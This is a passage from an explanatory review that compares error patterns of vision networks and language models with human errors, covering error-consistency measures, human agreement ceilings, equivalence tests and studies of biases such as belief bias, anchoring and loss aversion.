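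The choice of measure can change which model looks more human. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared a convolutional network with a Vision Transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. On cue-conflict images, the Vision Transformer had the higher κ with people. However, the convolutional network was closer to people in how often it mistook each of the 16 categories for each of the other 15.

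Language models allow a finer comparison because they assign a probability to each possible answer. If one model gives the first of two options a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, they choose opposite answers but barely differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended error consistency to use these probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as disagreement. It found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. The paper compared models only with one another. Applying the same measure to people would be harder, since a person usually gives one answer and no probabilities.

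### The human-to-human ceiling

People do not reach a κ of 1 with one another, because their attention wanders and their eyesight and visual experience differ. A model therefore shouldn't need a κ of 1 with people to count as human-like. Researchers instead compare the model's κ with the average κ between pairs of people, often called the human-to-human ceiling.

The ceiling on κ is very low for some tasks, such as mental rotation, in which a person judges whether two drawings show the same shape from different angles. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) found only weak agreement beyond chance between groups of people about which trials they got wrong, and its model did not reproduce their errors. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the model, because when people agree so little, even a model that worked exactly as they do would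 have a low κ.

The ceiling also depends on how difficult the images are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the distorted images from the 2021 study by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. People agreed much less about images so distorted that they could only guess, and the researchers left those images out of the comparison with models. For the rest, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement and divided each model's result by the corresponding figure for people.

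The ranking of models changed with difficulty. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were under moderate distortion, but further away under severe distortion. Models trained on both images and text ranked high in both cases. A study that pools easy and hard images may therefore favour one design because of the mixture it uses. In the 2026 study, Xu and colleagues found no model that approached the human ceiling overall, but they tested older systems such as CLIP, not recent general-purpose models.

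Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models in *More Accurate, Less Human*, from older image networks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 80 silhouettes, ten people had averaged 71.9% accuracy, with a human-to-human agreement ceiling of 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.589. The study does not cover newer models released since then.

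GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the same error rate, each identifying 81.2% of the silhouettes, but GPT-5.2 had higher error consistency with people (κ = 0.460, compared with 0.329 for Claude Opus 4.7). With only 80 images, the difference could be partly due to chance.

Agreement between people also varies widely around the average ceiling. Between pairs of people, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine as a group, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore about as consistent with the group as the people who agreed with it most. Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below the ceiling but within the range of individual people, so a score below the ceiling does not by itself show that a system is unlike any human.

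A model can reach the ceiling on one task without resembling people on another. Athreya and Malladi also showed the models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 made the usual human choice 40.4% of the time, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position. The study did not use the cue-conflict images or line drawings on which the networks of 2020 had differed most from people.

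### When are two error rates equal?

A finding of "no significant difference" between the error rates of a model and people means only that the data are too weak to rule out equal rates. A standard significance test assumes that the true rates are equal and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the answer is more than 5% of the time, researchers usually call the difference not significant. Readers often take this to mean that the model and people perform equally well, but small studies often get this result because their data are weak.

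A nonsignificant difference between two error rates does not show that the rates are equal. If a person fails 6 of 20 items and a model fails 11 of another 20, their error rates are 30% and 55%, but a standard test would not find the difference significant. With fewer items, a test is more likely to miss a real difference.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true human and model error rates differ by at least a set margin, rather than that they are equal. Researchers choose the margin before collecting data, as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the margin is 5 percentage points, they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a model error rate 5 or more points above the human rate and the other to rule out one 5 or more points below it. They can call the rates equivalent only if they can rule out both.

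In practice, this usually means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error. Drug regulators use the same method for generic medicines. They compare how much of the drug reaches the blood from the generic and from the original product, and require the whole interval for the ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125%.

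Two systems with identical error rates can still fail an equivalence test if the sample is too small. If each system fails 65 of 200 items and their errors are unrelated, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −7.7 to +7.7 points, which is too wide for an equivalence margin of 5 points. With 1,000 items and error rates of 32.5% and 33.5%, the interval would run from about −2.5 to +4.5 points, and the systems would pass.

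Error consistency affects this calculation when both systems answer the same items, because only items that one system fails and the other passes can create a difference between their error rates. With 45 shared failures, the interval for A and B narrows to about 5.2 points either side of zero, which is still slightly too wide to fit within the margin. If a study is meant to support a claim about people in general, its interval also has to allow for differences between the people who took part and those who did not.

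The researchers have to set the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can choose one wide enough to pass. Its size should depend on how they will use the result. For example, a difference of 5 points could matter a lot if the errors were missed warnings.

With enough data, two error rates can be both significantly different and equivalent within a set margin. If two systems each answer 10,000 items and fail 32.5% and 34.5% of them, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is clearly within a margin of 5 points.

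The same caution applies to κ. Athreya and Malladi describe Claude Opus 4.6 as having reached parity with people on the silhouettes because the confidence interval around its score contains the human ceiling. This shows only that they did not detect a difference with 80 images. To establish parity, they would need to choose a margin, such as 0.1 on either side of the ceiling, and test enough images for the whole interval to fit inside it. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, intervals for κ were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, so a convincing test would probably need at least several hundred silhouettes.

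## What could make the errors match?

Two systems can have equal error rates and a high κ without anyone knowing why their errors match. There are five main explanations for why a language model's errors might match those of a group of people, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A shared procedure | The match carries over to new items and to changed versions of the task. Whatever makes one system worse, such as a longer problem, also makes the other worse. |
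| Different procedures shaped by the same problem or environment | The average results match, but the order or timing of the errors may not. A system trained on the problem alone, without any human text, makes similar errors. |
| Imitation of human text, including text about the biases | The errors follow the text. They change when the training text or the prompt changes, and a model trained without human text lacks them. |
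| Items that are hard for any system | Unrelated systems fail on the same items. The match disappears among items of equal difficulty. |
| Coincidence or a flaw in the study | The match disappears when researchers retrain the model, reword the questions or score the answers differently. |

These explanations can overlap, because imitation concerns where an error came from and a shared procedure concerns how the system produces it now. For example, a child who learns column addition by copying a parent ends up with the parent's procedure.

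Much of the evidence comes from tests of biases, which are systematic departures from logic or from the choice that pays best on average.

### Belief and logic

People are much more likely to accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" than "All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects", because they believe the first conclusion. Both arguments have the same invalid form. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter of a problem affects how well people reason about it. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

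*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in language models. Its 2024 revision compares people with five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On arguments like those about roses and mice, both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", both were accurate whatever the content.

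The hardest task was a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They must pick the cards that could prove the rule false. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to pick D and 3. They do better when the rule is about the legal drinking age and the cards stand for customers. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of the five the difference was just short of statistical significance.

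Models also tended to fail on the same individual arguments as people, even among arguments of the same type. On the two easier tasks, they were less confident about problems that took people longer. On Wason's puzzle, however, their mistakes were different. People most often picked the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made that choice less often than people did, and were more likely to pick a card to which the rule does not apply, such as the F. This difference depended partly on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

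Content effects have since almost disappeared from some stronger models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, all from 2025, were at least 99% accurate and did less than 2 percentage points worse when logic and belief conflicted. The earlier match therefore depended on the model, and a model trained on human text need not show the bias.

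Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effect. Models may copy the poor inferences that people have written down, or people and models may both rely on belief because it usually helps. Most conclusions people encounter in daily life are believable, and so is most of the text a model has to predict. Their experiments could not distinguish between these origins.

### Items that are hard for any system

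Differences in difficulty can make unrelated systems fail on the same items. Suppose two systems use unrelated methods to answer 200 questions, and each gets 5% of the 100 easy questions and 60% of the 100 hard ones wrong. Both have an overall error rate of 32.5%, like systems A and B in the earlier example. If all the questions were equally hard, the two would share about 21 failures by chance. Here they share about 36, nearly all on hard questions, which gives a κ of about 0.34. κ would be about 0 if calculated for the easy questions alone or the hard questions alone.

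Researchers can check whether difficulty alone makes the errors match by comparing items of equal difficulty, or by adding another system known to work differently. If a simple statistical program fails on the same items as people and the language model, difficulty may be enough to explain the match.

Logical difficulty could explain some of the agreement between people and models on individual problems, but it cannot explain the content effect, because the arguments about roses and mice have the same logical form. Lampinen and colleagues compared arguments of the same type, but these still differed in wording and logical detail. A harder argument could slow people down and lower a model's confidence, even if people and the model worked through it in unrelated ways.

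Difficulty also depends on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of Poddar and colleagues' arguments correctly, so those arguments are not hard for every system. If an item is hard only for systems that work in a certain way, and two systems both fail on it, that is evidence that both work that way.

### Coincidence and flawed tests

A researcher who tests a model for 32 biases at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect one or two positive results even if the model has none of the biases. Chance during training can also change how strongly a model shows a bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times each on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of some connections. Of the 32 biases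 they measured, some were stable across the runs, but others were close to zero in one run and much larger in another.

Averages over the three runs were more reliable, and they correlated with the biases of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A match between people and a single trained model may still be partly due to chance in that training run, as it was with the past-tense networks.

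The wording of a test can also create a match or hide one. Earlier studies compared language models' moral judgements with people's. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that the way these studies presented the options had distorted the results, and they concluded that the earlier findings do not stand. Models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

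Scoring can cause similar problems. Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. Their 14 models averaged 10.8 percentage points, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest score, 46.9. However, they counted arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which gives a belief bias of 52 points.

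Llama 3.2 3B labeled roughly nine in ten of the arguments invalid, which may account for much of its score. The best models' near-zero scores are more trustworthy because those models were almost always right in both groups.

### Different procedures for the same problem

In some gambles, almost any learner that relies on a few recent results will make the same mistake. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) studied 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant or model made 100 choices between the same two options and saw the results of both after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points.

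People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and Gemini chose it 74% of the time when each prompt included the full history of results. By this measure, both gave too little weight to the rare loss. But the order of their choices was very different. After a 10-point loss, the models usually avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People's avoidance was weakest three rounds after the loss and then grew again. People who had just chosen the safe option also switched to the risky one more often after seeing it lose 10 points (58%) than after seeing it gain 1 (48%). The models showed no such reaction to surprise.

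Horowitz and Plonsky conclude that the models mostly chose the option with the best payoff in the previous round. Across the study's four tasks, this rule matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and on how it received the history, but only 67% of people's. They attribute the human pattern to people looking for patterns in the sequence of results.

The task explains why such different procedures led to the same error. The risky option does better in nine rounds out of ten, so a system that considers only the last round will usually choose it. A person who remembers five rounds at random will recall no losses 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and will then favour the risky option too. Only a much larger sample would reliably show that this option loses points on average.

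Training a model without human text tests more directly whether the text is needed. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained Arithmetic-GPT, a small model with about 10 million adjustable connections, on one million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. A rational gambler would value a bet in the same way, by multiplying the prize by its probability. The training data contained no sentences and no human choices. In one version of the data, probabilities and amounts appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, based on English phrases for probability and payments from British bank accounts.

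Zhu and colleagues then used the model's internal representation of each gamble in a regression to predict which gamble people would choose. The table compares how much of the variation in human choices this regression and other methods explained in choices13k, a large collection of gambling problems.

| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies | 70.8% |
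| Arithmetic-GPT, all probabilities and amounts equally common | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies but corrupted answers | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 21.0% |
| Prospect theory, a leading psychological model of risky choice | 51.5% |
| A neural network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% |

Training on arithmetic made a large difference to the predictions, while everyday frequencies added only 1.5 percentage points. The frequencies mattered more for the representations. Only the model trained on everyday frequencies with correct answers represented probabilities and amounts with distortions close to those psychologists find in people. This supports the idea that a problem and its environment can produce human-like patterns without human text.

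Arithmetic-GPT never chose a gamble, so the result does not show that it makes human errors. The predictions came from a regression that Zhu and colleagues had fitted to human choices. Their results for Meta's Llama 3 70B show how much this fitting can matter. When they asked the model to choose between gambles described in words, its answers explained only 14.2% of the variation in human choices. A regression fitted to human choices using the model's internal representations of the same descriptions explained 66.2%.

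### The case for a shared procedure

Some human-like effects in language models are hard to explain by copying, because people rarely write about them in a form a model could copy. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 was similarly less confident about close numbers. Ordinary text doesn't record how long a comparison took. It also probably contains more comparisons of neighbouring numbers than of distant ones, which should make close comparisons easier for the model.

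Psychologists often explain the human effect by supposing that people place numbers along a mental line, where close points are harder to tell apart. Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have something similar. If so, GPT-3 and people would share a way of representing numbers as well as a pattern of errors. However, the effect was absent when GPT-3 compared the positions of letters in the alphabet and reversed when it compared months of the year. Any shared representation would therefore have to be specific to size.

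Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, propose a broader common cause. Language models usually process text in order, so an early word can affect how the model processes every later word, but not the reverse. People also hear speech in order and can hold only a little of it in mind. Wu and colleagues argue that this would lead both to give too much weight to early information. Their main example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it.

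Researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that an irrelevant number generally had less effect the later it appeared in the text. In an experiment with 289 people, the number had more effect when it came before the background information than after it. In a second experiment, with 175 people, this difference grew when participants had to remember six digits rather than two. It was also larger in people with less working memory. These results are consistent with a constraint shared by models and people, because placing the number later generally reduced its effect on both, and an extra memory load made its position matter more for people.

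The claim that such biases are unavoidable is weaker. The proofs show at most that the order of information can affect a model's answer, not that early information must have the most influence or that a model cannot learn to ignore an irrelevant number. GPT-3 processes text in order too, but Shaki and colleagues found no anchoring when it estimated the length of strings of symbols. In some versions of their test, its estimates moved away from the irrelevant number. The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested gave the most weight to the latest information.

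The numbers in the first human experiment are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and spreads they give imply an effect of nearly 0.8, which is above that range.

If people and models share a procedure, the conditions that change a bias in one should change it in the other. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) gives preliminary evidence against a shared procedure for framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. Models told to act like people mostly failed to reproduce how mental load changed people's biases. Evidence from inside models may eventually be more informative. For example, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a finding that components carrying beliefs can interfere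 with those that work through an argument.

### Where models' decision biases come from

If models acquire biases by imitation, the source could be the pre-training text or the fine-tuning examples, many of which people also wrote. Itzhak and colleagues separated these sources by swapping the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo-7B and T5-11B on either the model's original fine-tuning data or the other model's. Three random seeds for each combination gave 12 models.

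Most of the biases were measured by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asked only what share of a budget to allocate, while the other first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant that the model showed the bias people usually show.

Of the 12 models, those with the same base model resembled one another more closely than those with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028 on a standard measure of how well items fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning modifies them.

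Even 0.104 indicates weak grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in both internal design and pre-training text, so either could explain the difference. A bias that comes from pre-training also need not be a copy of human errors, since relying on belief may help a model predict text. Simple copying does not explain why the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the two models had opposite biases on some tests. When judging valid arguments, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias and the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32. All these base models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now do much more training after pre-training.

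Text about human biases may be a source of bias in models. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this by describing human behaviour to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and then asking the models to make their own choices. They ran each condition 100 times per model.

In one study, models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices do not show that people like Tenits better, since the Tenits were worth more each time. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that would pay 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. The effect was about as large as in another study, where people had given up money to get their favourite currency.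 In every written answer, GPT-4o treated the uninformative choices as evidence of a preference for the currency.

However, the prompt encouraged this reading by presenting the choices as examples of how people "tend to treat them differently." There was no human comparison group, and human readers might have drawn the same conclusion.

The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It is measured by λ (lambda), which is 1 when losses and gains count equally and 2 when losses count twice as much. Yechiam and Tarabeih described to the models an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite, then offered the models coin-toss bets that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the description of loss-averse people and about 0.94 after the other. It made almost no difference whether the experiment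 was described as having 10,583 participants or 43. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar disregard for sample size in people in the early 1970s, so this result doesn't separate models from people.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then replaced the invented experiment with the abstract of one of three real scientific reviews, which had estimated people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models' λ rose with the review's estimate. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the review with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest, compared with 1.09 when it received no review. The effect was weaker in Qwen, whose λ was 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two reviews. With the full papers, GPT-4o's λ ranged from 1.52 to 1.08. A paper that describes loss aversion as an error can therefore make a model more loss averse.

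The prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so part of the effect may come from following that instruction. The experiment also changed the prompt rather than the training text, so it shows that a model can turn a description of a bias into biased choices, but not that its existing biases arose this way. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the scientific literature on biases and one without, and compare their choices.

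### Does imitation copy the procedure or only the answers?

A model that learned its errors from human text may also have learned the procedure behind them, because people write down arguments and worked solutions as well as answers. Memorised answers would not help with new problems, such as those that Lampinen and colleagues wrote, so the model must have learned something more general. Reasoning roughly as people do may be the most efficient way to predict what they will say about an endless variety of problems. People also learn many of their habits of reasoning from others, and a pupil who applies a method learned from a teacher is still using that method.

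Text leaves out most of what happens in a person's mind, and many different procedures could produce the same text. Training favours whichever procedure the network can learn most easily. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from human text to describe carrying the 1, but it added numbers in another way. Horowitz and Plonsky tested models that matched people's average choices, but the models' choices did not change over time in the way that would suggest a human procedure.

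*CogBias* (2026), which tests language models for four families of biases, argues that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. It attributes models' biases to statistical correlations in their training data, and people's to mental shortcuts shaped by evolution and limited resources. But this contrast is about origins, and evolution and training on text could in principle arrive at the same procedure, just as two pupils can learn column addition from different teachers.

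The cause may also differ from one bias to another. GPT-4o showed only slight loss aversion until the prompt described loss-averse people, which suggests that it was reproducing the behavior rather than applying a settled way of weighing losses. GPT-3's difficulty with close numbers is more likely to come from how it processes numbers, because its training text contained few examples of that difficulty to copy.

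### How much should a match change the odds?

Bayes' theorem shows how these alternatives affect the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, researchers start with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model and people share a process, which could be a human-like procedure that the model learned by imitation. The researchers first find that the error rates match, and then that the same items cause the errors.

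| Evidence | Probability if the process is shared | Probability if it is not | Odds afterwards | Chance of a shared process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Error rates match | 80% | 30% | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Failed items also match | 70% | 5% | 28 to 3 | about 90% |

The match in rates multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7. The match in items multiplies them by 70/5, or 14.

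Multiplying the odds twice assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the process is shared. For example, among systems that don't share a process, those with matching error rates must be no more likely than the rest to fail on the same items. But if two systems have equal error rates because both fail on the hard items, they will also tend to fail on the same items. If 35% of the systems with equal rates but different processes also match on items, instead of 5%, the second match only doubles the odds, and the chance of a shared process rises from 40% to 57%.

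The 5% figure must also include matches that arise from any cause other than a shared process. If hard items caused the errors in one-tenth of the cases without a shared process, and half of those cases produced a match, hard items alone would account for the full 5%. Researchers therefore need to compare items of equal difficulty before using such a low figure.

Selective reporting also weakens the evidence. If researchers test a model for five unrelated biases and report only one whose rate matches people's, the evidence depends on the chance of finding at least one match in five tests. That chance is 83% for systems with different processes, compared with 30% for a single test, and almost 100% for systems with a shared process. The reported match would then raise the probability of a shared process only from 20% to about 23%.

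## Which tests can tell a shared process from a look-alike?

A language model that looks only one digit ahead for carries and a pupil who forgets to carry from the tens to the hundreds can both write 302 for 147 + 255. In 162 + 275, the tens digits add to 13, so the model detects the carry and writes 437, while the pupil forgets it again and writes 337. An observer therefore learns more about which process is at work from one sum like 162 + 275 than from a hundred like 147 + 255.

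Researchers have several ways to find cases where a shared process predicts one result and a rival explanation, such as imitation or item difficulty, predicts another. Most of these tests are better at showing that two systems differ than at showing that they work alike.

### Inputs built to separate systems

Two networks that recognise handwritten digits may agree on nearly every ordinary example, which gives no reason to prefer either as a model of human vision. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), by Tal Golan and colleagues, proposes building images on which the networks disagree. A program adjusts an image's pixels until one network confidently classifies it as a 3 and the other as a 7. The researchers then ask people what they see. People cannot agree with both networks, so their answer counts against at least one. The researchers don't need a correct label for the image, because they compare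 the networks with people's answers.

In 2020, Golan and colleagues published a version that compared networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks closest to people had learned to model the images themselves, rather than only how to label them, but none fully explained people's answers. In 2023, Golan and other colleagues applied the method to text, using pairs of sentences that two language models ranked in opposite orders of likelihood. Of nine models, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came closest to people's judgements, but it also had substantial failures.

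The network that does best in such a comparison is only the best of those tested. If two networks share a flaw, the method may never expose it, because an image that both get wrong in the same way does not make them disagree.

Model metamers test which information a network discards. The term comes from the study of colour, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye discards the difference. To make a model metamer, researchers record a network's activity at one layer as it processes a photograph, then adjust another image until that image produces nearly the same activity there. From that layer on, the network processes the two images almost identically. If people discard the same information as the network, they should recognise the same object in both images.

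Jenelle Feather and colleagues tried this in 2023 with more than a dozen image networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their results. People could still make some sense of images matched at an early layer, but images matched at a deep layer looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave a similar result. Training the networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them, helped more than other remedies but did not close the gap between networks and people.

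Much of the difference seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that deep-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable, but matching several networks at once produced recognisable ones. This favours the information all the networks need for the task and removes some of their individual quirks.

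The result also depends on how researchers search for the images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested metamers on other networks instead of people, and those networks also had trouble classifying the deep-layer metamers of ordinary networks. A different search method found images that were much further from the original photograph, yet these networks classified them far more accurately. A network treats a vast number of images as equivalent, so one metamer that people can't recognise proves that the network and people differ, but it doesn't show how typical that metamer is of those images.

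Making a metamer requires access to a network's internal activity. Developers of the leading closed models don't give outsiders that access, so independent researchers cannot run this test on those models.

### Errors at each step of a problem

A wrong answer to a word problem can result from misreading the text, planning the wrong calculation or making an arithmetic slip. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal et al., 2024) tested these steps separately. For each step, the researchers chose a feature that makes problems harder for children and generated 500 pairs of new problems that differed in that feature. The table gives an example for each step and the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study.

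| Step | Easier for children | Harder for children | GPT-4 Turbo, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. | Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. | 90.4% and 72.4% |
| Planning the calculation | Alice gives Bob 3 of her apples. | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. | 99.2% and 91.4% |
| Doing the arithmetic | The sum needs no carry. | The sum needs a carry. | 99.6% and 99.6% |

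Both problems in the first row ask how many apples Bob has, and both require subtraction. Children find the second harder because the word "more" suggests addition.

Opedal and colleagues ran each test on 23 combinations of model and prompt, using 2023 versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The misleading word significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of the 23. Nearly all the models also did worse on comparisons than on transfers. Carrying made a significant difference in only one combination. The models therefore resembled children in the two steps that involve language, but mostly not in the arithmetic. An overall error rate would have hidden this difference.

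The missing carry effect is less certain than the count suggests. GPT-4 Turbo made almost no arithmetic errors, so its results could not show an effect. When the smaller Llama 2 models answered without writing out their reasoning, their accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower on sums with a carry. These differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but they are in the same direction as in children, who also make more errors on sums with a carry.

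Imitation could explain the effects on the first two steps. In a sample from three public collections of word problems, Opedal and colleagues found 260 transfer problems and 18 comparison problems. Of the comparisons, 15 used the helpful wording and 3 the misleading one. A model trained on such text would get more practice on the versions that children find easier. The researchers consider imitation more plausible than a shared procedure, but they do not rule out the latter.

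Written reasoning often widened the accuracy gap between problems with helpful wording and those with a misleading word. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the gap was only 4.6 points when it answered directly, but 38.4 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning improved its accuracy on both kinds of problem, but far more on those with helpful wording. This shows that a bias can grow as a model becomes more accurate, so a model's overall progress is a poor guide to whether its errors still resemble people's.

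### Does matching effort mean matching steps?

Reasoning models write chains of thought of varying length before they answer, and researchers can compare those lengths with the time people take. The comparison measures relative complexity, which Pylyshyn counted as evidence of a shared procedure.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues made this comparison using tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they did not time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Of the seven kinds of problem in the published study, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid changes into another took the most of both.

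In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) cite an average correlation of 0.57 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among problems of the same kind, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between the averages for the seven kinds of problem was 0.97, but it is based on only seven data points.

Systems that use different procedures can produce such a correlation. To sort 10, 20 and 40 shuffled cards, selection sort needs 45, 190 and 780 comparisons, while insertion sort needs about 30, 111 and 426 on average. The two counts are almost perfectly correlated because more cards mean more work for either method. Only a change that affects the methods differently can distinguish them, such as putting the cards nearly in order beforehand, which reduces the comparisons for insertion sort but not for selection sort.

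The psychologist Marin Dujmović made a similar objection to the study. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing an alignment in effort that needs an explanation, and were not claiming that people and models follow the same steps. On this reading, the correlation shows that both spend more effort on problems that demand more, which could be true of any system that solves problems efficiently.

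Finer comparisons are more informative. Hu and Wang checked whether the features that slow people down in arithmetic also lengthen a model's reasoning. Carries reliably slowed people down when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025, showed the same pattern in its token counts, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not clearly show it. A model that wrote more only because the question was longer would be unlikely to reproduce this difference. However, a model that writes out the school method will add a phrase for each carry, whether or not carrying is difficult for it.

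Hu and Wang also varied a setting meant to control how much the models reason. The correlations with people hardly changed, which Hu and Wang take as evidence against a coincidence. This evidence is weak because the setting also hardly changed the length of the arithmetic reasoning and had only modest effects on the other tasks, so there was little reason to expect the correlations to change.

Hu and Wang cite an earlier result that is evidence against simple imitation, because copying a model's written reasoning was not enough to preserve its match with human effort. Developers often train a smaller model on the written reasoning of a larger one. The smaller models kept the form of the long reasoning, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they learned from.

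Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems whose difficulty is hard to judge from their form. The 120 participants saw the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Arthur removed the effect of text length, since longer stories take longer to read. The remaining correlations between people's response times and the token counts of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

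DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training a model to reason is what makes its effort resemble people's.

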